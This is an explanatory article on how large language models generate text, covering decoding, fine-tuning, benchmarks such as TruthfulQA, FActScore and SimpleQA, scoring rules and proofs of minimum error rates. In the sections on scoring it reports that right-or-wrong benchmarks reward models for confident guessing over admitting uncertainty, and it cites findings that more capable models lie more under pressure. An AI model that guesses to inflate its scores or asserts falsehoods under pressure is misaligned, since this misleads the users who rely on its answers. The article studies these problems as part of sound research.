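# Controlling large language model output and making it more accurate: the techniques of the early 2020s and the evidence on them

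## How language models produce text, and what control and accuracy mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Prediction alone gives users little control over what a model writes and no assurance that it is true. From about 2020, researchers worked intensively on both problems. Their techniques act on this process at many points, from the text used to train the model to checks on the finished answer.

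### From a prompt to probabilities

The text that a user gives a model is called the prompt. Software first splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, a token averaged about 0.7 words (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer recalculates these numbers, called activations, using the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

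At this point the model has written nothing. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one token on the basis of those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No factor in this product measures whether the text is true, so a false sentence can have a high probability if it resembles what people tend to write at that point.

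### How decoding picks a token

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary contains only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Perth", with invented scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of roughly 60%, 30% and 10%. Decoding can either always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which would give a wrong city about four times in ten.

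Two settings adjust how the next token is drawn. Temperature, written t, divides every score before softmax. A value below 1 makes the most likely token more probable, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.8, "Canberra" alone falls short, but "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 0.9, so "Perth" is dropped.

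| Next token | Score | t = 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 60% | 79% | 47% | 67% |
| Sydney | 1.3 | 30% | 19% | 33% | 33% |
| Perth | 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 19% | 0% |

Nucleus sampling has removed one wrong answer here and made the other slightly more likely, because it works only on probabilities. Random drawing can produce "Sydney" even from a model that ranks "Canberra" first. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) gives a common account of false output that does not cover this case, describing such errors as cases where the model gives a false answer a higher probability than the true one.

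Always taking the likeliest text would avoid that second kind of error, but it tends to make longer writing repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text fell into loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. When they instead drew from the full set of probabilities, the text could become nonsense, because the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens were together probable enough that one was sometimes chosen. They proposed nucleus sampling as a compromise. These problems mostly affect open-ended writing such as stories, and are milder where the input largely determines the output, as in translation.

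### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A model gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text.

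Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of material. The model may be given examples to imitate, or rewards, which are scores for its replies that the training tries to raise. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with replies written by people for the first step in turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model meant to do as its users ask. Examples can also go into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them for GPT-3. These change what the model writes next but not its weights.

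### Why control became a research problem around 2020

GPT-3 could write short passages that passed for human writing. For each model they tested, Brown and colleagues asked roughly 80 American participants whether news articles of about 200 words were written by a person or a machine. Participants judged correctly 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately poor model, but only 52% of the time when they came from the largest GPT-3 model. Guessing would give 50%.

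The researchers needed a workaround to get GPT-3 to write a news article at all, however. When they supplied only a plausible first sentence, the model often continued it as if it were a tweet and added invented replies. They solved this by placing three earlier news articles in the prompt. Users had to write a request as a text to continue, and could not count on the result. Brown and colleagues also consulted professional threat analysts about how highly skilled and well-funded hostile groups, such as state-sponsored ones, might use language models. The assessment was that the models might not be worth a large investment to such groups, partly because methods for "controlling" the content were "still at a very early stage".

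Ouyang and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions, and a larger model can get better at prediction without following instructions any better. On a web page, for example, a question may be followed by another question instead of an answer. Models trained only to predict would therefore make up facts, produce abusive text or ignore what the user asked for.

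Some work on control predates GPT-3. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model trained on texts that each began with a label, called a "control code". A user could then supply a label to influence what the model wrote after it.

### Control and accuracy

Control means making the output have a chosen property, such as a topic, a tone, a length, a format or the absence of insults. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) express this by adding a condition C to every factor of the product above, so that the model predicts each token from both the preceding text and the condition. They also require the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied. For example, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" stays on topic but fails because it isn't fluent.

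Accuracy means making the statements in the output true. A model's output can be accurate without being controlled, or the reverse. Suppose a teacher asks for the capital of Australia in one cheerful sentence of fewer than ten words, suitable for a child, and the model replies, "Australia's capital is the sunny city of Sydney!" The reply follows every instruction but is false. A dull paragraph that named Canberra would be accurate but would break most of the instructions. Liang and colleagues also treat control and knowledge as separate dimensions, and point out that a method for controlling sentiment need not prioritize factual accuracy.

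Some techniques treat truth as another property to control, but accuracy is harder to measure and to reward in training than length or tone, because checking it requires knowledge from outside the text. A reader can judge the length and tone of the teacher's sentence by reading it, but must know something about Australia to tell whether it is true.

### Factuality, faithfulness and truthfulness

Accuracy has more than one meaning in this research. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. Faithfulness is agreement with a document given to the model, whether or not the document is true. Truthfulness means not asserting what one has reason to think false.

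A tourist leaflet might say that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923. Work on the bridge began that year, but it opened in 1932. If a user asks a model to summarise the leaflet and it writes "The bridge opened in 1923", the summary is faithful to the leaflet but not factual. If the model corrected the date without comment, the summary would be factual but would no longer match what the leaflet says.

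Whether the first summary is truthful depends on what other information the model had. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard takes account of the information available to the system and of what AI of its time could understand. Repeating the leaflet's wrong date as fact would probably be negligent for a famous bridge, whose opening date appears in many texts, but would not be for an obscure footbridge if the leaflet were the only source. "According to the leaflet, the bridge opened in 1923" passes on all three counts, because it makes a true claim about the leaflet and no claim about the bridge.

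Authors use "truthful" and "honest" in different ways. Evans and colleagues call a system "truthful" if it states (almost) only what is true, and "honest" if it states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because it doesn't require deciding what an AI system believes, and because an honesty standard would reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, accept that belief is hard to establish and define it by behaviour. They ask the model a question several times in neutral terms and count a consistent answer as its belief. By the same check, a model that regularly gives 1932 as the bridge's date when it isn't shown the leaflet had reason to doubt the leaflet. Evans and colleagues also note that a system that asserts nothing trivially meets all such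 definitions, so evaluations need to count abstentions, replies such as "I don't know", as well as errors.

Hallucination usually means a plausible falsehood from a language model, but the word also covers statements that a given source does not support. Some computer scientists dislike it because it suggests a mind that misperceives, but it is standard in the literature. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used the word in the second sense, so they could count a true statement as a hallucination. One news article in their study covered the race for mayor of London without mentioning the year. A machine summary correctly added "2016", as did the journalist who had summarised the article for the BBC.

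Machine summaries rarely contained such correct additions. Trained annotators examined summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the single-sentence machine summaries. Over 90% of the models' additions from outside the article were wrong, though pretrained models made true additions more often. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on whether a summary should be strictly faithful to the article.

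### Where one can intervene

This process can be changed at several points. Liang and colleagues list retraining, fine-tuning, rewards, prompts, internal representations and decoding. Anh-Hoang and colleagues also include supplying documents and correcting finished text. The weights can also be edited directly, without training.

| Place | What changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The examples the model imitates, or the scores its replies earn | Yes |
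| Prompt | The instructions and examples the model reads | No |
| Choice of token | The rule that picks from the probabilities | No |
| Activations | The numbers that represent the text during processing | No |
| Weights | A few stored numbers, by direct calculation | Yes |
| Supplied documents | The sources placed in the model's input | No |
| Finished text | What a check removes, corrects or sends back | No |

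### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these interventions in different ways, which support different kinds of conclusion. Mathematical proof gives the most certain results. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero "true probability", meaning that it could occur at that point in the language the model imitates. This helps to explain why nucleus sampling avoids nonsense. The model can still complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", however, because people do write that. Other proofs address why base models err. All these proofs hold only under their stated assumptions.

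A controlled experiment compares versions of a system that differ in one respect. Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of the same size and architecture, so the only difference was InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data. The judges they hired preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the preference. Further experiments are needed to establish how far the result applies to other models or to judges with other tastes.

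Ren and colleagues tested 30 finished models and, for 27 of them, compared the scores with the computing power used in training. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in order) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models also differed in their data, makers and fine-tuning, so the correlations cannot identify a cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that design decisions and fine-tuning account for the differences in honesty, which is plausible but would need a controlled experiment to confirm.

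Finally, investigators audit systems in public use. They put questions to the public version of a product or check answers that real users received. An audit tests the whole product, including any search tool and any hidden instructions from the company, so it comes closest to measuring what people are told. But auditors usually cannot see which component caused an error, and the company may change the product before anyone can repeat the test.

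## How the accuracy of generated text is scored

To test whether a technique makes a model more accurate, researchers usually score the model's text on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the output. Three benchmarks recur in this literature. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, FActScore measures how much of a longer text a reference work supports, and SimpleQA tests the recall of obscure facts.

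### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested models for "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because people often write them. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model.

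The model answers each question in a full sentence, and a person judges the answer using true and false reference answers. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a human participant with internet access was truthful on 94%. The model's answers were both truthful and informative on 21% of the questions, and the human's on 87%.

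Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When GPT-3 models were asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was just "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attributed this pattern to larger models being better at learning what people write, including their mistakes.

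Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so odd wording, rather than misconceptions, might have caused the errors. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these altered questions. Rephrasing the original questions changed the scores little, and the trend of larger models doing worse on them also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which had not been used to select the questions. Misconceptions are therefore a better explanation than wording, though Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses to do with meaning.

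The trend with size did not last. By January 2025, the most capable models often had the highest scores, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). This is consistent with the original explanation, since Lin and colleagues had expected fine-tuning and better prompts to help where size alone would not.

Many researchers used a cheaper multiple-choice version, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true reference answers compared with the false ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a short series of simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on this version without using the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a version that offers two answers per question. *Judging by the Cover* reports that even in that version, a simple statistical model can tell true answers from false ones by six surface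 features, including length and whether the answer opens with a negation.

TruthfulQA covers neither long texts nor extended conversations, and a high score does not show that a model is reliable in a specialised field. It also does little to distinguish the leading models in 2026. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the saturated benchmarks, on which modern models score too well for the differences to mean much. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford web page, lists the original multiple-choice version as not saturated, but its data cover 150 models from an early edition of a public leaderboard.

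### FActScore

A biography can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, instead split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked every claim against a chosen source. For one text y,

f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in y)

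and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the texts it did not decline to write. Suppose a model writes, "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician, born in Paris in 1815." The sentence makes four claims: that she was English, that she was a mathematician, that she was born in Paris and that she was born in 1815. She was born in London, so three of the four hold and the sentence scores 75%.

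Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to mark each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which searches the web and could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, scored 71.5%.

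The claim-by-claim results also showed where errors were more common. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. In all three systems, claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, which a test with one-line answers could not show.

A claim that Wikipedia does not support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found seven that contradicted no particular sentence. Annotators had rejected these after reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. In three other cases the annotators had made a mistake, and in one Wikipedia was wrong. The method also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, that support is never debatable and that all claims matter equally, so a wrong nationality lowers the score no more than a wrong film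 title does.

FActScore measures the precision of what a model writes but not how much it leaves out. Min and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna models of equal size had almost the same score, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims on average and Alpaca's 17. One accurate biography of Mary I of England omitted how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. A technique can therefore raise the score by making a model write less, which is why Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals.

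In 2023 the benchmark clearly distinguished between models, with scores ranging from about 17% to 40% among those with seven billion weights. *OpenFActScore* (2025) still used the same two steps, extracting claims and validating them. It is an open question whether the original biographies still distinguish between the leading models of 2026.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have one short, indisputable answer. This format avoids the difficulties of scoring long text. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

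Human annotators wrote each question so that the answer would not change over time, and supplied a web page as evidence. They could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues discarded the question if the two answers disagreed.

A ChatGPT grader compares the model's reply with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. A reply is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. A reply that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", is "not attempted".

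The third grade shows differences that accuracy alone would hide. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% wrongly, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% wrongly, and declined 35%. Wei and colleagues also used the questions to measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage were right more often when they gave higher figures, but they consistently overstated their accuracy.

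Wei and colleagues called it an open research question whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. SimpleQA also covers topics unevenly. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and suspected that single annotators had written many of the similar questions. Their cleaned version, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions.

SimpleQA still separated leading models in early 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran it on four of them that February for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and accuracy ranged from 37% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Gemini 3 Pro. SimpleQA is less useful for testing whole products. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as web search get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified.

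### Counting errors and refusals

When a response can be graded as right, wrong or declined, the same results can produce very different scores. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and declines 5. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong and declines 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right ÷ all questions | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 45% | 15% |
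| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 15 ÷ 55 = 27% |
| Right ÷ questions attempted | 50 ÷ 95 = 53% | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| F-score | 51% | 56% |
| Points when an error costs 1 | 50 − 45 = 5 | 45 − 15 = 30 |
| Truthful by TruthfulQA's rule (right or declined) | 55% | 85% |

A does better on accuracy and worse on everything else. The second and third rows could both be called the "hallucination rate", so a figure under that name means little without its denominator. Kalai and colleagues use the term for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is how often a user would receive a false answer. The other rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. This rate can mislead when a model makes few errors. A model that gets 98 questions right and 2 wrong has a rate of 100%.

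Wei and colleagues combined accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, but pointed out that it still rewards some guessing. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted, so an extra answer raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Model B would raise its score, on average, by answering any question it had more than a 28% chance of getting right.

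Subtracting points for errors closes this loophole, but someone has to choose the penalty. In the example, A and B tie when the penalty is one sixth of a point per error, and B scores higher with any larger penalty. With a penalty of 9 points, which Wei and colleagues also discuss, A would score −355 and B −90, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

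Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or a refusal. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They also prove that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in base models. Later training could teach a model to decline in such cases, but a refusal always scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right scores more than zero on average. They give the example of a stranger's birthday, where naming a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and answering "I don't know" has none.

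A penalty for errors changes the best policy. Let p be the model's chance of being right and L the number of points an error costs. The average score for answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

and declining scores 0. Answering is better when this expression is positive, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty the threshold is 0, so the model should always answer. It rises to 50% at L = 1, 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. Giving L/(1 + L) of a point for declining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

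The rule also explains why models A and B tie. A attempted 35 more questions than B and got 5 more right, a success rate of one in seven, which is exactly the threshold when L = 1/6.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations behind four popular leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even so, a grader following its instructions may give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, because it doesn't help the user, and give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

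Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes far more errors. By OpenAI's figures, its older o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of them.

The mathematics establishes which policy earns the highest score. The claim that models keep guessing because developers pursue such scores is a separate, causal one. It is plausible, because developers choose data and training methods partly by benchmark results, but a survey of benchmarks cannot prove it.

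### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested whether this would change the case for adopting a simple check against false answers, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer. Later experiments with repeated sampling use more elaborate versions of this check.

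The team ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the check. They first asked each question alone, then added the scoring rule. Where the rule set no penalty, it included an instruction to always give a best guess, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

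| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, error costs 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

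The first column of scores is plain accuracy, which fell for all four models when the check was on. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the check, even though it greatly reduced errors. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Once the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty.

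The check also raised every score in the second column, where errors lost a point but the models had not been told so. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt affected scores even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty was stated, about the same gain as the check alone had produced. Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess.

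GPT-5-mini changed even more. In Kalai and colleagues' runs, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong on the plain questions. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and overtook o4-mini, which had 20.2% right. How often these models decline to answer therefore depends partly on their instructions, and a low accuracy score may be due as much to declined questions as to missing knowledge.

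The models did not adjust enough to higher penalties. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

The main weakness of the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test without one is closer to ordinary use. The experiment also did not train any model under the new scoring, so it does not show whether adopting such scores would lead to models that make fewer false statements when no threshold is stated.

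### How reliable the graders are

Human graders do not fully agree with one another. When two annotators checked the same FActScore biographies, they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. For TruthfulQA, an outside researcher compared one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7. Lin and colleagues suspected that the researcher was mistaken on some of these.

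Automatic graders come close to human judgement on short answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to judge TruthfulQA answers, and it matched human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies and disagreed with the ChatGPT grader on two.

Long texts are harder to grade automatically. Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim against them. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a smaller model combined with a second statistical test, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones. As a result, it rated 65.1% of the claims in ChatGPT's own biographies as supported, while human annotators had found 58.3%. The combined method's mistakes largely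 cancelled out, giving 58.7%, but it underrated PerplexityAI by almost 10 percentage points. Both graders ranked the three systems in the right order.

The grader's error varies in size and direction with the text, so a technique that changes a model's style might change its score without changing its accuracy. Small gains in an automatic FActScore are therefore weak evidence of better accuracy unless people have checked a sample.

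Answer keys contain errors too. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and traced 2.8% of the answers to real faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed. Haas and colleagues later removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The two figures are compatible because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty key makes a question look hard. As models improve, such faults account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

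A model's score also depends on how precise its numerical answers must be. The original answer key gave 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader rejected a model's answer of 2,111,532. When Haas and colleagues rewrote the numerical answers as acceptable ranges, the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

Test questions can also leak into training data. All three benchmarks are public, so a model trained later on web text may have seen the questions and answers, in which case a correct reply shows only that it has memorised the test. The score cannot distinguish this from learning the same fact legitimately, for example from Wikipedia. Haas and colleagues warn that gains on SimpleQA may partly come from models fitting the quirks of the benchmark, but they did not measure how much. One safeguard is to keep some questions private,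 as was done for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. An unusually high score on the public questions would then stand out by comparison.

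## What can be proved about errors and about control

Unlike a benchmark score, a proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models not yet built. Researchers have proved that base models must make certain errors, and have derived what reward training would produce if it worked perfectly. They have also designed methods that guarantee something about their output, though the guarantees are often narrower than their names suggest.

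### From writing to recognising valid text

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for base models by relating writing text to judging whether a given text is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For the study of hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. They assume that the training data contain only valid texts, so the model cannot have copied its errors from them.

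Let p be the distribution the training texts come from and p̂ the distribution the base model has learned. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to texts in E.

The classification task works as follows. Half the test texts come from p and are therefore valid, and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can act as the classifier. It labels a text x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and labels it an error otherwise. If err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test texts that it labels wrongly, then

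err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the texts above the threshold.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model writes errors. One is accepting an erroneous text because the model's probability of writing it is above the threshold, 1/|E|. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there.

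The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and reject valid texts, because the model gives them a probability at or below the threshold. Suppose these texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to texts at or below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to errors, and this is again about twice the 15% of the test that the classifier got wrong.

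Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability as a group, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to make that correction. Fine-tuning optimizes for other objectives and can undo this calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The bound still holds for such a model, but a large δ can make it too weak to be useful.

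One familiar cause of misclassification is using the wrong kind of model. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. Modern models use far more context but have other weaknesses. For example, they process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. In the 2025 preprint from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 in ten trials.

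### Facts that appear only once

Even a good model fails where there is no pattern to learn. Knowing a million birthdays does not help anyone work out another. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

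err ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, s estimates how often the model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its training data.

The training data contain no information about those answers, so in the full proof Kalai and colleagues can treat each one as a random draw made after training. On average, the classifier then has an error rate of one half on these questions. The general bound doubles the classifier's error, so this half becomes the full share of unseen questions.

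Suppose that s is 20%, that each question has 364 wrong dates, and that miscalibration is zero. The second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples, N | Third term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The usual summary, that a base model errs on at least the share of facts seen once, is thus a close approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it says "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training data and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem,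 because a model that reproduces the usual rate of abstention still guesses the rest of the time.

The theorem assumes that answers are random and independent, that each fact has only one wording, and that training questions resemble users' questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last two assumptions fail. A model could do better than the bound suggests when answers follow a pattern.

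For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, the bound is uninformative, and models rarely get these facts wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear in many places, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### An empirical test of the bound

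In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between facts seen only once in training and false statements by controlling how often facts were repeated. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

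A slope of one half does not by itself violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the share of once-seen facts. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it. Their results therefore support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

They then changed miscalibration while keeping the once-seen share fixed. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples, which made the models overconfident about the people in those examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

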